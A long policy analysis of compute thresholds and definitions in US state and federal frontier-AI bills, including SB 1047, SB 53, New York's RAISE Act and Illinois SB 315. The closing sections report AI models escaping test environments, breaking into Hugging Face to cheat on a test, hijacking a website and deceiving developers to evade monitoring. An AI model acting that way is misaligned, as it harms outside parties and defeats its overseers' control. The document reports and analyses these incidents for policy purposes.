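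David Sacks, an investor who has served as Trump's adviser on AI, objected to the draft in a post the day after Politico published it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. Sacks accepts that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warns that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

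Sacks has a good point about compute. As the earlier example showed, 10,000 H100 chips can pass 10^25 operations in 30 days. That is 7.2 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Developing a model costs more, since a company also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. Many start-ups can still raise enough money, and the cost will fall as chips improve, so a rule that used only the 10^25 threshold would cover more start-ups every year.

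The usual reply is that a second condition, on the developer's size, keeps start-ups out. In a July press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin argued that the FRONTIER Act would leave smaller innovators free of unnecessary federal rules by tying coverage to large investments in AI research. Under the bill's July text, a start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would have to spend about 70 times that amount on AI development to reach the large tier.

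This reply answers most of Sacks's objection, provided that the size condition applies to every costly duty. If a bill applied it only to the strictest duties, as California does, smaller companies would still have to meet the others. A dollar threshold also needs occasional updating, because inflation and a growing AI market will push more companies above it, but this happens much more slowly than the cost of compute falls. A start-up may pass 10^25 operations with only thirty employees, but it would have to become a large company to pass a high revenue or spending threshold.

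The threshold could still cover start-ups that modify other companies' models. Suppose a small company spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. If the original training counts towards the company's total, its model is above the threshold. A condition on company size would exempt the company. Without one, lawmakers would need something like the European Commission's one-third rule for modifiers.

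The size condition also excludes small companies with dangerous models. A thirty-person company could distil a model that is very good at hacking, and it would probably fall below both the compute threshold and the size threshold. If the bill applies only to large developers, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would still not cover such a company.

A bill can also cover more models without being stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft but would be licensed under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk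 of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the section that overrides state laws.

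## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed strict safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. A year later he signed SB 53, which imposes much lighter duties. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its definitions, and all three states use the threshold of 10^26 operations from the 2023 federal order. The remaining differences are small, but one could affect whether an ordinary business that adapts someone else's model has to comply.

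### SB 1047 and its cost test

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models". According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of a database of AI laws, a model had to pass two tests:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
- That computing would have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

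Because the test used market prices, a company could not fall below $100 million just by owning its chips or negotiating a discount.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, *SB 1047*, shows that an earlier version set no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

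The cost test was meant to protect small developers permanently. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation unless a new law changed them. If the agency had lowered the main threshold to 10^25 operations, a start-up with a $14 million training run would still have been exempt. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, says the bill did not apply to developers below these dollar figures, apart from some whistleblower rules and duties for owners of very large computing clusters.

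As computing gets cheaper, a model can fall below a cost threshold without being any less dangerous. Training with 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. That costs $140 million at $2 an hour, but only $98 million at $1.40 an hour, at which point the law no longer covers the model.

SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies of their models from causing mass casualties or other grave harm. Its definition of these copies appears to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, although someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests for far less. Lawmakers almost certainly did not intend this, because the bill elsewhere lists removing safeguards among the modifications that developers had to consider.

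Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He then convened the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 followed the group's advice on transparency but kept the 10^26 threshold, so his objection still applies. SB 53 mainly changed developers' duties. It mostly requires them to publish information and report incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

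### SB 53's four definitions

SB 53 narrows its scope in four steps. AGORA reproduces the definitions:

1. A *foundation model* is an AI model that meets three conditions: its training data is broad, its developer designed it to give general rather than specialised output, and people can adapt it to many different tasks.
2. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
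3. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power.
4. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The first step in SB 53's definition excludes some models that SB 1047 would have covered. The vetoed bill would have applied to any AI model above its thresholds, including one trained only on proteins. SB 53 exempts such a model, whatever its size, unless it meets all three conditions for a foundation model. The design condition differs from the EU's test of what a model is "capable of" because it depends partly on the developer's aims.

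Under the third step, a company that plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the day training starts, before the run passes the threshold.

The fourth step can lag behind a fast-growing company. If a developer's revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, it does not count as a large developer until January 2028. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

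The duties depend on how many of these definitions a company meets:

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Trains only foundation models below the threshold | None |
| Frontier developer | Publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk; respect whistleblower protections |
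| Large frontier developer | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of its risk assessments; regularly send the state summaries of risks from using its models internally; give staff an anonymous way to report concerns |

The short transparency report contains little more than a product page would. It gives the developer's website and a way to contact them, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

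According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, only large frontier developers face SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that hides a serious incident breaks the law but doesn't face these penalties. New York's law and the Illinois bill, as the state Senate passed it, also limit their penalties to large frontier developers. The states therefore can't easily enforce the duties of a frontier developer that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing.

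California's legislature knew that SB 53 left out some risks. It included a formal finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require another law.

### Whose compute counts after fine-tuning

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run towards a model's total but does not specify who must have carried out that run. This matters when a company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further. In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

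Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose the original model uses 500 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. Airbnb then fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations.

- The original training took 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Airbnb's fine-tuning takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^9, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $4,000.

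If all of a model's training counts, no matter who did it, Airbnb has made a frontier model. Its revenue is well above $500 million, so it could be a large frontier developer and have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from a customer-service assistant. A ten-person start-up that built the same assistant would also be a frontier developer, but with lighter duties, because the revenue test only determines which frontier developers are large.

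If only a company's own computing counts, Airbnb is exempt, but so are companies whose main business is AI. Curl names Cursor (a coding tool), Harvey (a legal assistant) and Character.AI (chatbot characters). They could fine-tune open-weight models and sell products with capabilities at or near the frontier, with little oversight under SB 53.

Curl thinks the statute seems to favour counting all the training. That is right for the definition of a frontier model, but someone who trains such a model is a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Airbnb would have used 3 × 10^21 operations, about 0.003 percent of the threshold, so the better reading is that its model is a frontier model but Airbnb is not a frontier developer. Counting later training would still stop a company from avoiding the threshold by dividing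 its own training into stages that each fall below it.

A court could disagree, and the result for Airbnb would then be very different from the result under SB 1047 or the European Commission's guidelines:

| Rule | Compute the modifier must use to become responsible | Is Airbnb covered in this example? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25, costing more than $10 million | No |
| European Commission's guidelines | More than a third of the original, here 4 × 10^25 | No |
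| SB 53, counting everyone's training | Any fine-tuning | Yes |
| SB 53, counting only the company's own | More than 10^26 | No |

Under the reading that exempts Airbnb, a company could train this open-weight model with another 9 × 10^25 operations, three quarters of the amount used in its original training, without becoming a frontier developer. But SB 1047 and the Commission's guidelines would both treat that company as responsible for the new model.

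Curl suggests counting all the training but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft and exempt Airbnb, though Curl accepts that it creates new ambiguities. Lawmakers would have to decide how much AI development is substantial, and many large companies now employ hundreds of AI engineers. A separate threshold for fine-tuning, as in SB 1047, would be simpler because a company knows how much computing it has used itself.

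Any rule that counts the original training also requires knowing how much compute that training used. If Alibaba keeps that figure secret, neither Airbnb nor California can tell whether the fine-tuned model is above 10^26 operations. The European Commission's guidelines give modifiers a substitute figure for such cases, but SB 53 does not.

### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. In the text of the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either of the following:

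- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million;
- a model made by distilling such a model, at a computing cost above $5 million.

As in SB 1047, the cost was an estimate at market prices. It covered only the final training run, so a developer did not have to include failed experiments.

The distillation clause addressed a gap in SB 53, which never mentions distillation. At $2 per chip-hour, the clause's $5 million threshold for distilled models corresponds to about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens. This is about 28 times lower than 10^26 operations.

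The clause applied only if the smaller model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so it was partly a capability test. It also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. A developer that used the larger model only to score a smaller model's attempts, as in reinforcement learning, could have argued that this was not distillation. The clause also required the larger model to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model distilled from another distilled model was exempt.

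A more important limit was the definition of a *large developer*, because only large developers had duties under the act. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties. The distillation clause mainly affected companies that trained a very large model, kept it private and released a small version of it. Under SB 53, such a company is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the small one.

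### Why New York removed the cost test and the distillation clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. She had opened negotiations with a text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the resulting amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amendments repealed the original article and replaced it with one that uses California's definitions.

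The main reason was uniformity. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that technology lobbyists argued state laws should match so that companies would know what to expect. Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the change for the same reason in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). Hochul wrote that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a message quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025).

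None of these statements explains what was wrong with covering distilled models. The clause seems to have disappeared because SB 53 had no similar clause. Uniformity is a reasonable aim for disclosure rules, but it doesn't show that California's definition was better.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) concludes that both versions cover the most advanced developers. That is probably true of the companies that lead the market today, but the two versions treat other companies quite differently. The table shows four imaginary ones:

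| Company | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Spends $3 billion training models above 10^26; revenue of $20 million | All duties | Lighter duties, with no civil penalty |
| Trains one model above 10^26 for $80 million; revenue of $2 billion | None | All duties |
| Trains a huge private model, then releases a version distilled for $6 million | Duties cover both models | Duties cover only the private model |
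| Distils a competitor's model for $6 million and trains nothing else | None | None |

The first row shows the main loss in coverage. City & State New York notes that many AI developers attract huge investments but have little revenue, and that Chinese developers generally earn less than American ones. The second row shows a gain in coverage that critics of the amendments tend to overlook. Once it costs less than $100 million to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the original act would have exempted even a rich company that trained one, while the amended act covers it.

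According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's universities when they do academic research. SB 53 has neither limit. Models can easily meet the geographic condition, since an online chatbot with users in New York presumably operates there. MultiState suggests that this condition could help the act survive a claim that New York is interfering with trade between states.

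New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement with a new state office, which will publish a list of those that file. California has no such list. New York's list will show which companies accept that they are covered, so outsiders can ask why a particular company is missing. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Illinois and a difference in wording

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in the California and New York laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

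The version that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, words three definitions differently:

- **Frontier developer.** California and New York ask whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Illinois covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model.
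- **Deploy.** None of the states counts giving a model to outsiders primarily for development or evaluation as deployment. Illinois adds research to these exceptions, so a developer could share a model with university researchers before publishing its transparency report.
- **Artificial intelligence model.** California and New York define this as a kind of "system". Illinois defines artificial intelligence but leaves "model" undefined.

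The first difference could matter to Airbnb because the Illinois wording does not tie the computing power to a particular person, and the specifications it refers to include the original training run. A regulator that wanted to count Alibaba's training would therefore have a stronger case in Illinois than in California. The drafters may only have meant to shorten a clumsy sentence, and "using" still most naturally refers to what the company itself used. Even so, the three states may reach different answers for a company that fine-tunes very large open-weight models.

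Whether a company counts as a large frontier developer matters more in Illinois, the first state to require such developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. Under the Senate's version, audits begin in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. If a company like Airbnb were classified as a large frontier developer, it would have to hire auditors with expertise in frontier AI safety to examine its use of a customer-service assistant.

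### How California can revise its definitions

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its compute thresholds. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but lawmakers removed that power. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to pass a new law.

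LawAI warned in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that California's AI laws would probably leave out provisions for updating definitions unless someone championed them. It expected any definition to become too broad, too narrow or both as the technology changed. SB 53's annual report should at least bring such errors to lawmakers' attention.

The department must consider whether each definition still has the right target. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. It asked the public for comments until June 1, 2026, according to the California Department of Technology. The law also gives it three practical aims:

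- Developers should be able to tell as early as possible, ideally before training, whether a definition will cover them.
- The determination should be simple.
- Outsiders should be able to verify it.

These aims support keeping a compute threshold and a dollar figure. A capability test produces results late, and Curl's test of a "substantial" AI business is not simple. Counting the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher would close an obvious gap, but outsiders could rarely verify the figure. Training compute itself is also hard to verify, since developers often keep it secret. Spending on computing would identify well-resourced companies better than revenue does, but outsiders would usually find it harder to check.

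The aims don't determine what the compute threshold should be. As developers train larger models, the department could recommend raising it to keep the law focused on the frontier. But a higher threshold would exempt models with the same abilities that worried lawmakers in 2025, and the EU's relative standard has the same weakness. The legislature's finding about models behind the frontier is a good reason not to raise the threshold just because the leading developers are training larger models.

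If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendations with that definition, as far as doing so is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, the department would have to consider replacing California's $500 million test with the bill's test, which combines revenue and spending.

A change to California's law would not change the laws in the other two states. New York's office must publish annual reports starting in 2028, with any recommended updates, and the Illinois Senate's version requires similar reports from 2029. The uniform definitions that companies lobbied for may not last long unless the three legislatures act together. New York's office can also adopt regulations to implement the act, so it could issue the first official answer on whose compute counts after fine-tuning.

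## How well the compute thresholds have sorted real models

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some at the frontier. The state laws' definition of a "frontier model" therefore leaves out some models that lawmakers probably meant to cover.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones were below the threshold or by how much. That may also depend on whether the compute used to train a larger model counts towards a smaller one distilled from it. Anthropic had a reason to publicise the gap, since its draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10^25. But the gap spares Anthropic some duties, which makes McCandlish's statement easier to believe.

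Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer under SB 53. A company needs only one model above 10^26 to qualify as a frontier developer, and the word "most" does not rule out one. SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, so Anthropic does not have to publish one for a model below the threshold. It publishes long reports on its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for models below the threshold.

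### Open-weight models below the EU's threshold

Developers of open-weight models often publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate training compute. The table shows four such models.

| Model | What the developer published | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion parameters used per token, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
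| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 32 billion parameters used per token, 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, August 2025) | 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s | about 3 × 10^24 | No |

The first three estimates come from the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D. The last one assumes that OpenAI's chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. Even at the full speed that the European Commission gives for the H100, the total would be only 7.5 × 10^24.

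DeepSeek also published its chip-hours, which allows a check. The main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second, or 35 percent of the Commission's figure for the H100. That speed is believable for the similar chips DeepSeek used.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. The EU's threshold therefore put the weaker model in the tier for systemic risk and left out the stronger one, unless the Commission chose to designate it.

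In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. According to DeepSeek, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, against 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1. The extra training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of V3's total. That brought R1's total to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'.

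The EU's higher tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, and R1 matched them on mathematics. A good score in a mathematics contest doesn't make a model dangerous, though, and nobody has shown that R1 could cause a catastrophe.

### Why capable models need less training compute

According to LawAI, better algorithms, distillation, and more compute used when a model answers could make models below a threshold worth regulating.

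Estimates vary widely on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. A Reason Foundation commentary, *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates a doubling time of about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to fourteen.

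How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. An ability that needed 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need 10^25 by the end of 2027 if the required compute halves every eight months, or by early 2030 if it halves every sixteen. Either way, Reason Foundation points out, a fixed threshold would miss efficient new models while still covering older, less efficient ones.

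Distillation is faster still. DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and trained it on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek's own models had produced. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, each pass through them took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 3.2 × 10^10 parameters × 8 × 10^9 tokens). The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the same contest. When DeepSeek instead trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, the model scored only 47 percent.

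The Center for Data Innovation notes that a developer can also make a cheap model from an expensive one by storing its parameters less precisely (*quantization*) or deleting those that contribute little (*pruning*). Both methods make the model cheaper to run and keep much of its ability.

The compute a model uses to answer a question does not count toward the thresholds. R1 needs about 1.5 × 10^15 operations to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. A user who has it try a problem a hundred times and keeps the best attempt uses a hundred times as much compute and will often get a better answer, but in law it is still the same model, with 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

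Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, since SB 53 counts the compute used for it and the Commission's guidelines seem to as well. But it can improve a model with less compute than a bigger pretraining run would need. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, because OpenAI had put its effort into this later stage of training. Until then, each new GPT generation had used far more compute than the last.

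### What compute can and cannot predict

Compute still gives some indication of a model's ability. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI compared eleven families of language models and tried to predict the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. For models with ten times as much compute, predictions of the average score on a set of hard reasoning tasks were off by about 6 percentage points on average, while predictions for single tasks were off by 18 points.

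An average error of 6 points is respectable. However, legislators worry about particular tasks, such as finding security flaws or designing a pathogen, and performance on those is harder to predict. A regulator can infer from a threshold that a model is probably strong overall, but can infer much less about whether it can help make a weapon.

Compute also predicts capability less well when the models come from different years. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the usual formula, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model 7.2 × 10^23, about a fifth as much. Compute ranks models of the same generation fairly well, but a threshold that stays in a statute for five years applies to several generations.

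### How many models are above the thresholds

The opposite worry is that the thresholds will soon cover too many models. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The projection extrapolates from earlier trends in the number of notable models and the compute used to train them. The total above the threshold could be higher, because the projection counts only notable models, such as those that advance the state of the art, have many users or are widely cited.

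Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning reached broadly similar figures using a different method in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected how much compute the world would use for training, then divided it between large and small models in the same proportions as in earlier years. They expect between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25.

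Epoch estimated that eight models exceeded the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP in August 2024, and that more than 30 did by June 2025. Some of that increase may come from Epoch getting better at identifying such models, but most of it is probably real.

These projections assume that developers will keep making their training runs larger, but according to McCandlish, one of the leading developers mostly released models below 10^26 in 2026. Either other companies are crossing the threshold in greater numbers, or the count is growing more slowly than Epoch expected. It is hard to tell which, because companies now rarely publish their training compute totals.

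The Center for Data Innovation treats the rising count as a sign that the threshold covers too many models, because lawmakers meant it to cover a handful. This assumes that lawmakers cared about the number of models rather than what the models can do. If all 200 models in 2030 are dangerous, the law should cover all of them. The counts show that the class is growing but not how many of its models are harmless, which nobody seems to have tested.

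Counting models also exaggerates the burden. Most of the heavier duties in SB 53 fall on companies, and a company with ten frontier models needs only one safety framework. The $500 million revenue test further limits how many companies have these duties. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, predicts that more developers will come into scope as computing gets cheaper, but many of them would have only the lighter duties.

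### The defence of compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these errors. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that developers can estimate training compute in advance and that it is still the best available way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but that it should not determine which precautions a developer has to take. California's expert group likewise wanted early risk evaluations and assessments of a model's effects to follow this first filter, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

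Defending a compute threshold as a first filter makes sense when the law allows further assessment. The EU lets providers contest the classification of models above 10^25 operations and lets regulators designate models below it, but the American state laws do neither. In California, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained with 5 × 10^25 is not, regardless of what tests show about their risks. Compute alone decides the classification there, which the expert group had advised against.

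A filter should also lean toward including too many models, provided that the next step requires little work. For a small developer in California, that step is mainly a short transparency report, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for the report than for the safety framework. SB 53 uses 10^26 operations for both.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in triggered no duty in California

A compute threshold can also be blamed for a gap in another part of the law. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in, though SB 53 did not require it to.

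Accounts of the reason differ:

- California officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, records. "Threshold" here refers to the seriousness of the incident and has nothing to do with compute.
- KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, gives two reasons. Developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.
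- OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That suggests the models escaped the law because OpenAI had not yet released them.

None of these accounts blames the 10^26 threshold. The statute's own wording mostly supports the state's explanation. SB 53 recognises four types of *critical safety incident*:

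1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

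The first and third types require a death or an injury, and nobody reported one. The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53*, which requires a single incident to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The break-in fits that description, but it did far too little damage to qualify.

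The fourth type comes closest because it requires no injury. It excludes behaviour within an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit that behaviour, which is presumably the exclusion KQED means. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not trying to make them deceive the company. The exclusion better fits another case in KQED's report, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in April to break out of an isolated system, and it did. For the Hugging Face break-in, the harder questions are whether the models deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A strict regulator might have answered yes to both, but California's evidently did not.

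The models' unreleased status is a weaker explanation, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its deployment. Cal OES also asks developers for periodic summaries of the risks from using frontier models internally, on *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state page where they file their reports. If the same unreleased models had killed someone, OpenAI would have had to report it. But OpenAI is right that SB 53 does not require companies to monitor models for such behaviour during training.

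All four types of incident involve a frontier model, so the compute threshold would have mattered only if the two models were below it. Given McCandlish's statement, a future incident could realistically involve a model below the threshold. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could escape and injure someone without creating a duty to report.

The same definition missed other incidents. Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, lists intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models and a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. KQED asks how often such incidents have happened at companies that chose not to disclose them. That question is especially awkward for SB 53 because the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. The summer's break-ins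 were among the best evidence available.

The EU's rules did better this time. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in, and notes that the company told the AI Office. The paper also warns that the Act may not cover the next break-in.

Although OpenAI had no duty to report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November for failing to secure and monitor its tests. By then OpenAI had acknowledged 79 other incidents in which models escaped control or got into outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

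### Proposed repairs

OpenAI's request, published in August, would change what developers must watch for but not the definition of a frontier model. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which OpenAI describes as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description would have covered the Hugging Face incident without requiring an injury. It would not cover a model that breaks into its own developer's systems, or one that escapes to the internet without compromising anyone's confidential information.

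OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, an executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, doubted that smaller competitors could afford such safeguards as easily as OpenAI can. OpenAI itself says the safeguards have caused great cost and delay. The objection is somewhat valid for a company that has few customers and has trained a model with just over 10^26 operations. Limiting the new duty to large frontier developers would easily address it.

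*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises a state report that Newsom released on November 18. Its recommendations go further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, development and release, and be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incident, which fits the view that the break-in fell outside the rules because of how they defined an incident.

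The words "all AI companies" are again too broad, since they could cover even a firm that only trains a model to sort invoices. Lawmakers will need some test of size or capability to make the proposal workable, and the governor's summary does not offer one. Newsom leaves office in January, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature that month.

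The first bill, State Senator Josh Becker and Bonta's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, came on December 7. It targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. According to Focal News, it would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to such work and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. They would also have to publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would verify. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter.

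Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories "moving fastest", but did not name them. A rule like this can't become over-inclusive as a compute threshold can, because it covers five laboratories however many models exceed 10^26. Better algorithms don't weaken it either. Like Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, it regulates developers rather than particular models, so a company could not escape it by releasing a small distilled version.

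But ranking laboratories by speed can give odd results. A laboratory that starts far behind and catches up quickly is moving faster than the leader, and a leader that pauses for six months to improve its security might drop out of the top five. Identifying the five would also require measuring progress at every serious laboratory. And the number five is unrelated to danger. If seven companies can build self-improving AI, the bill would leave two of them free to do so.

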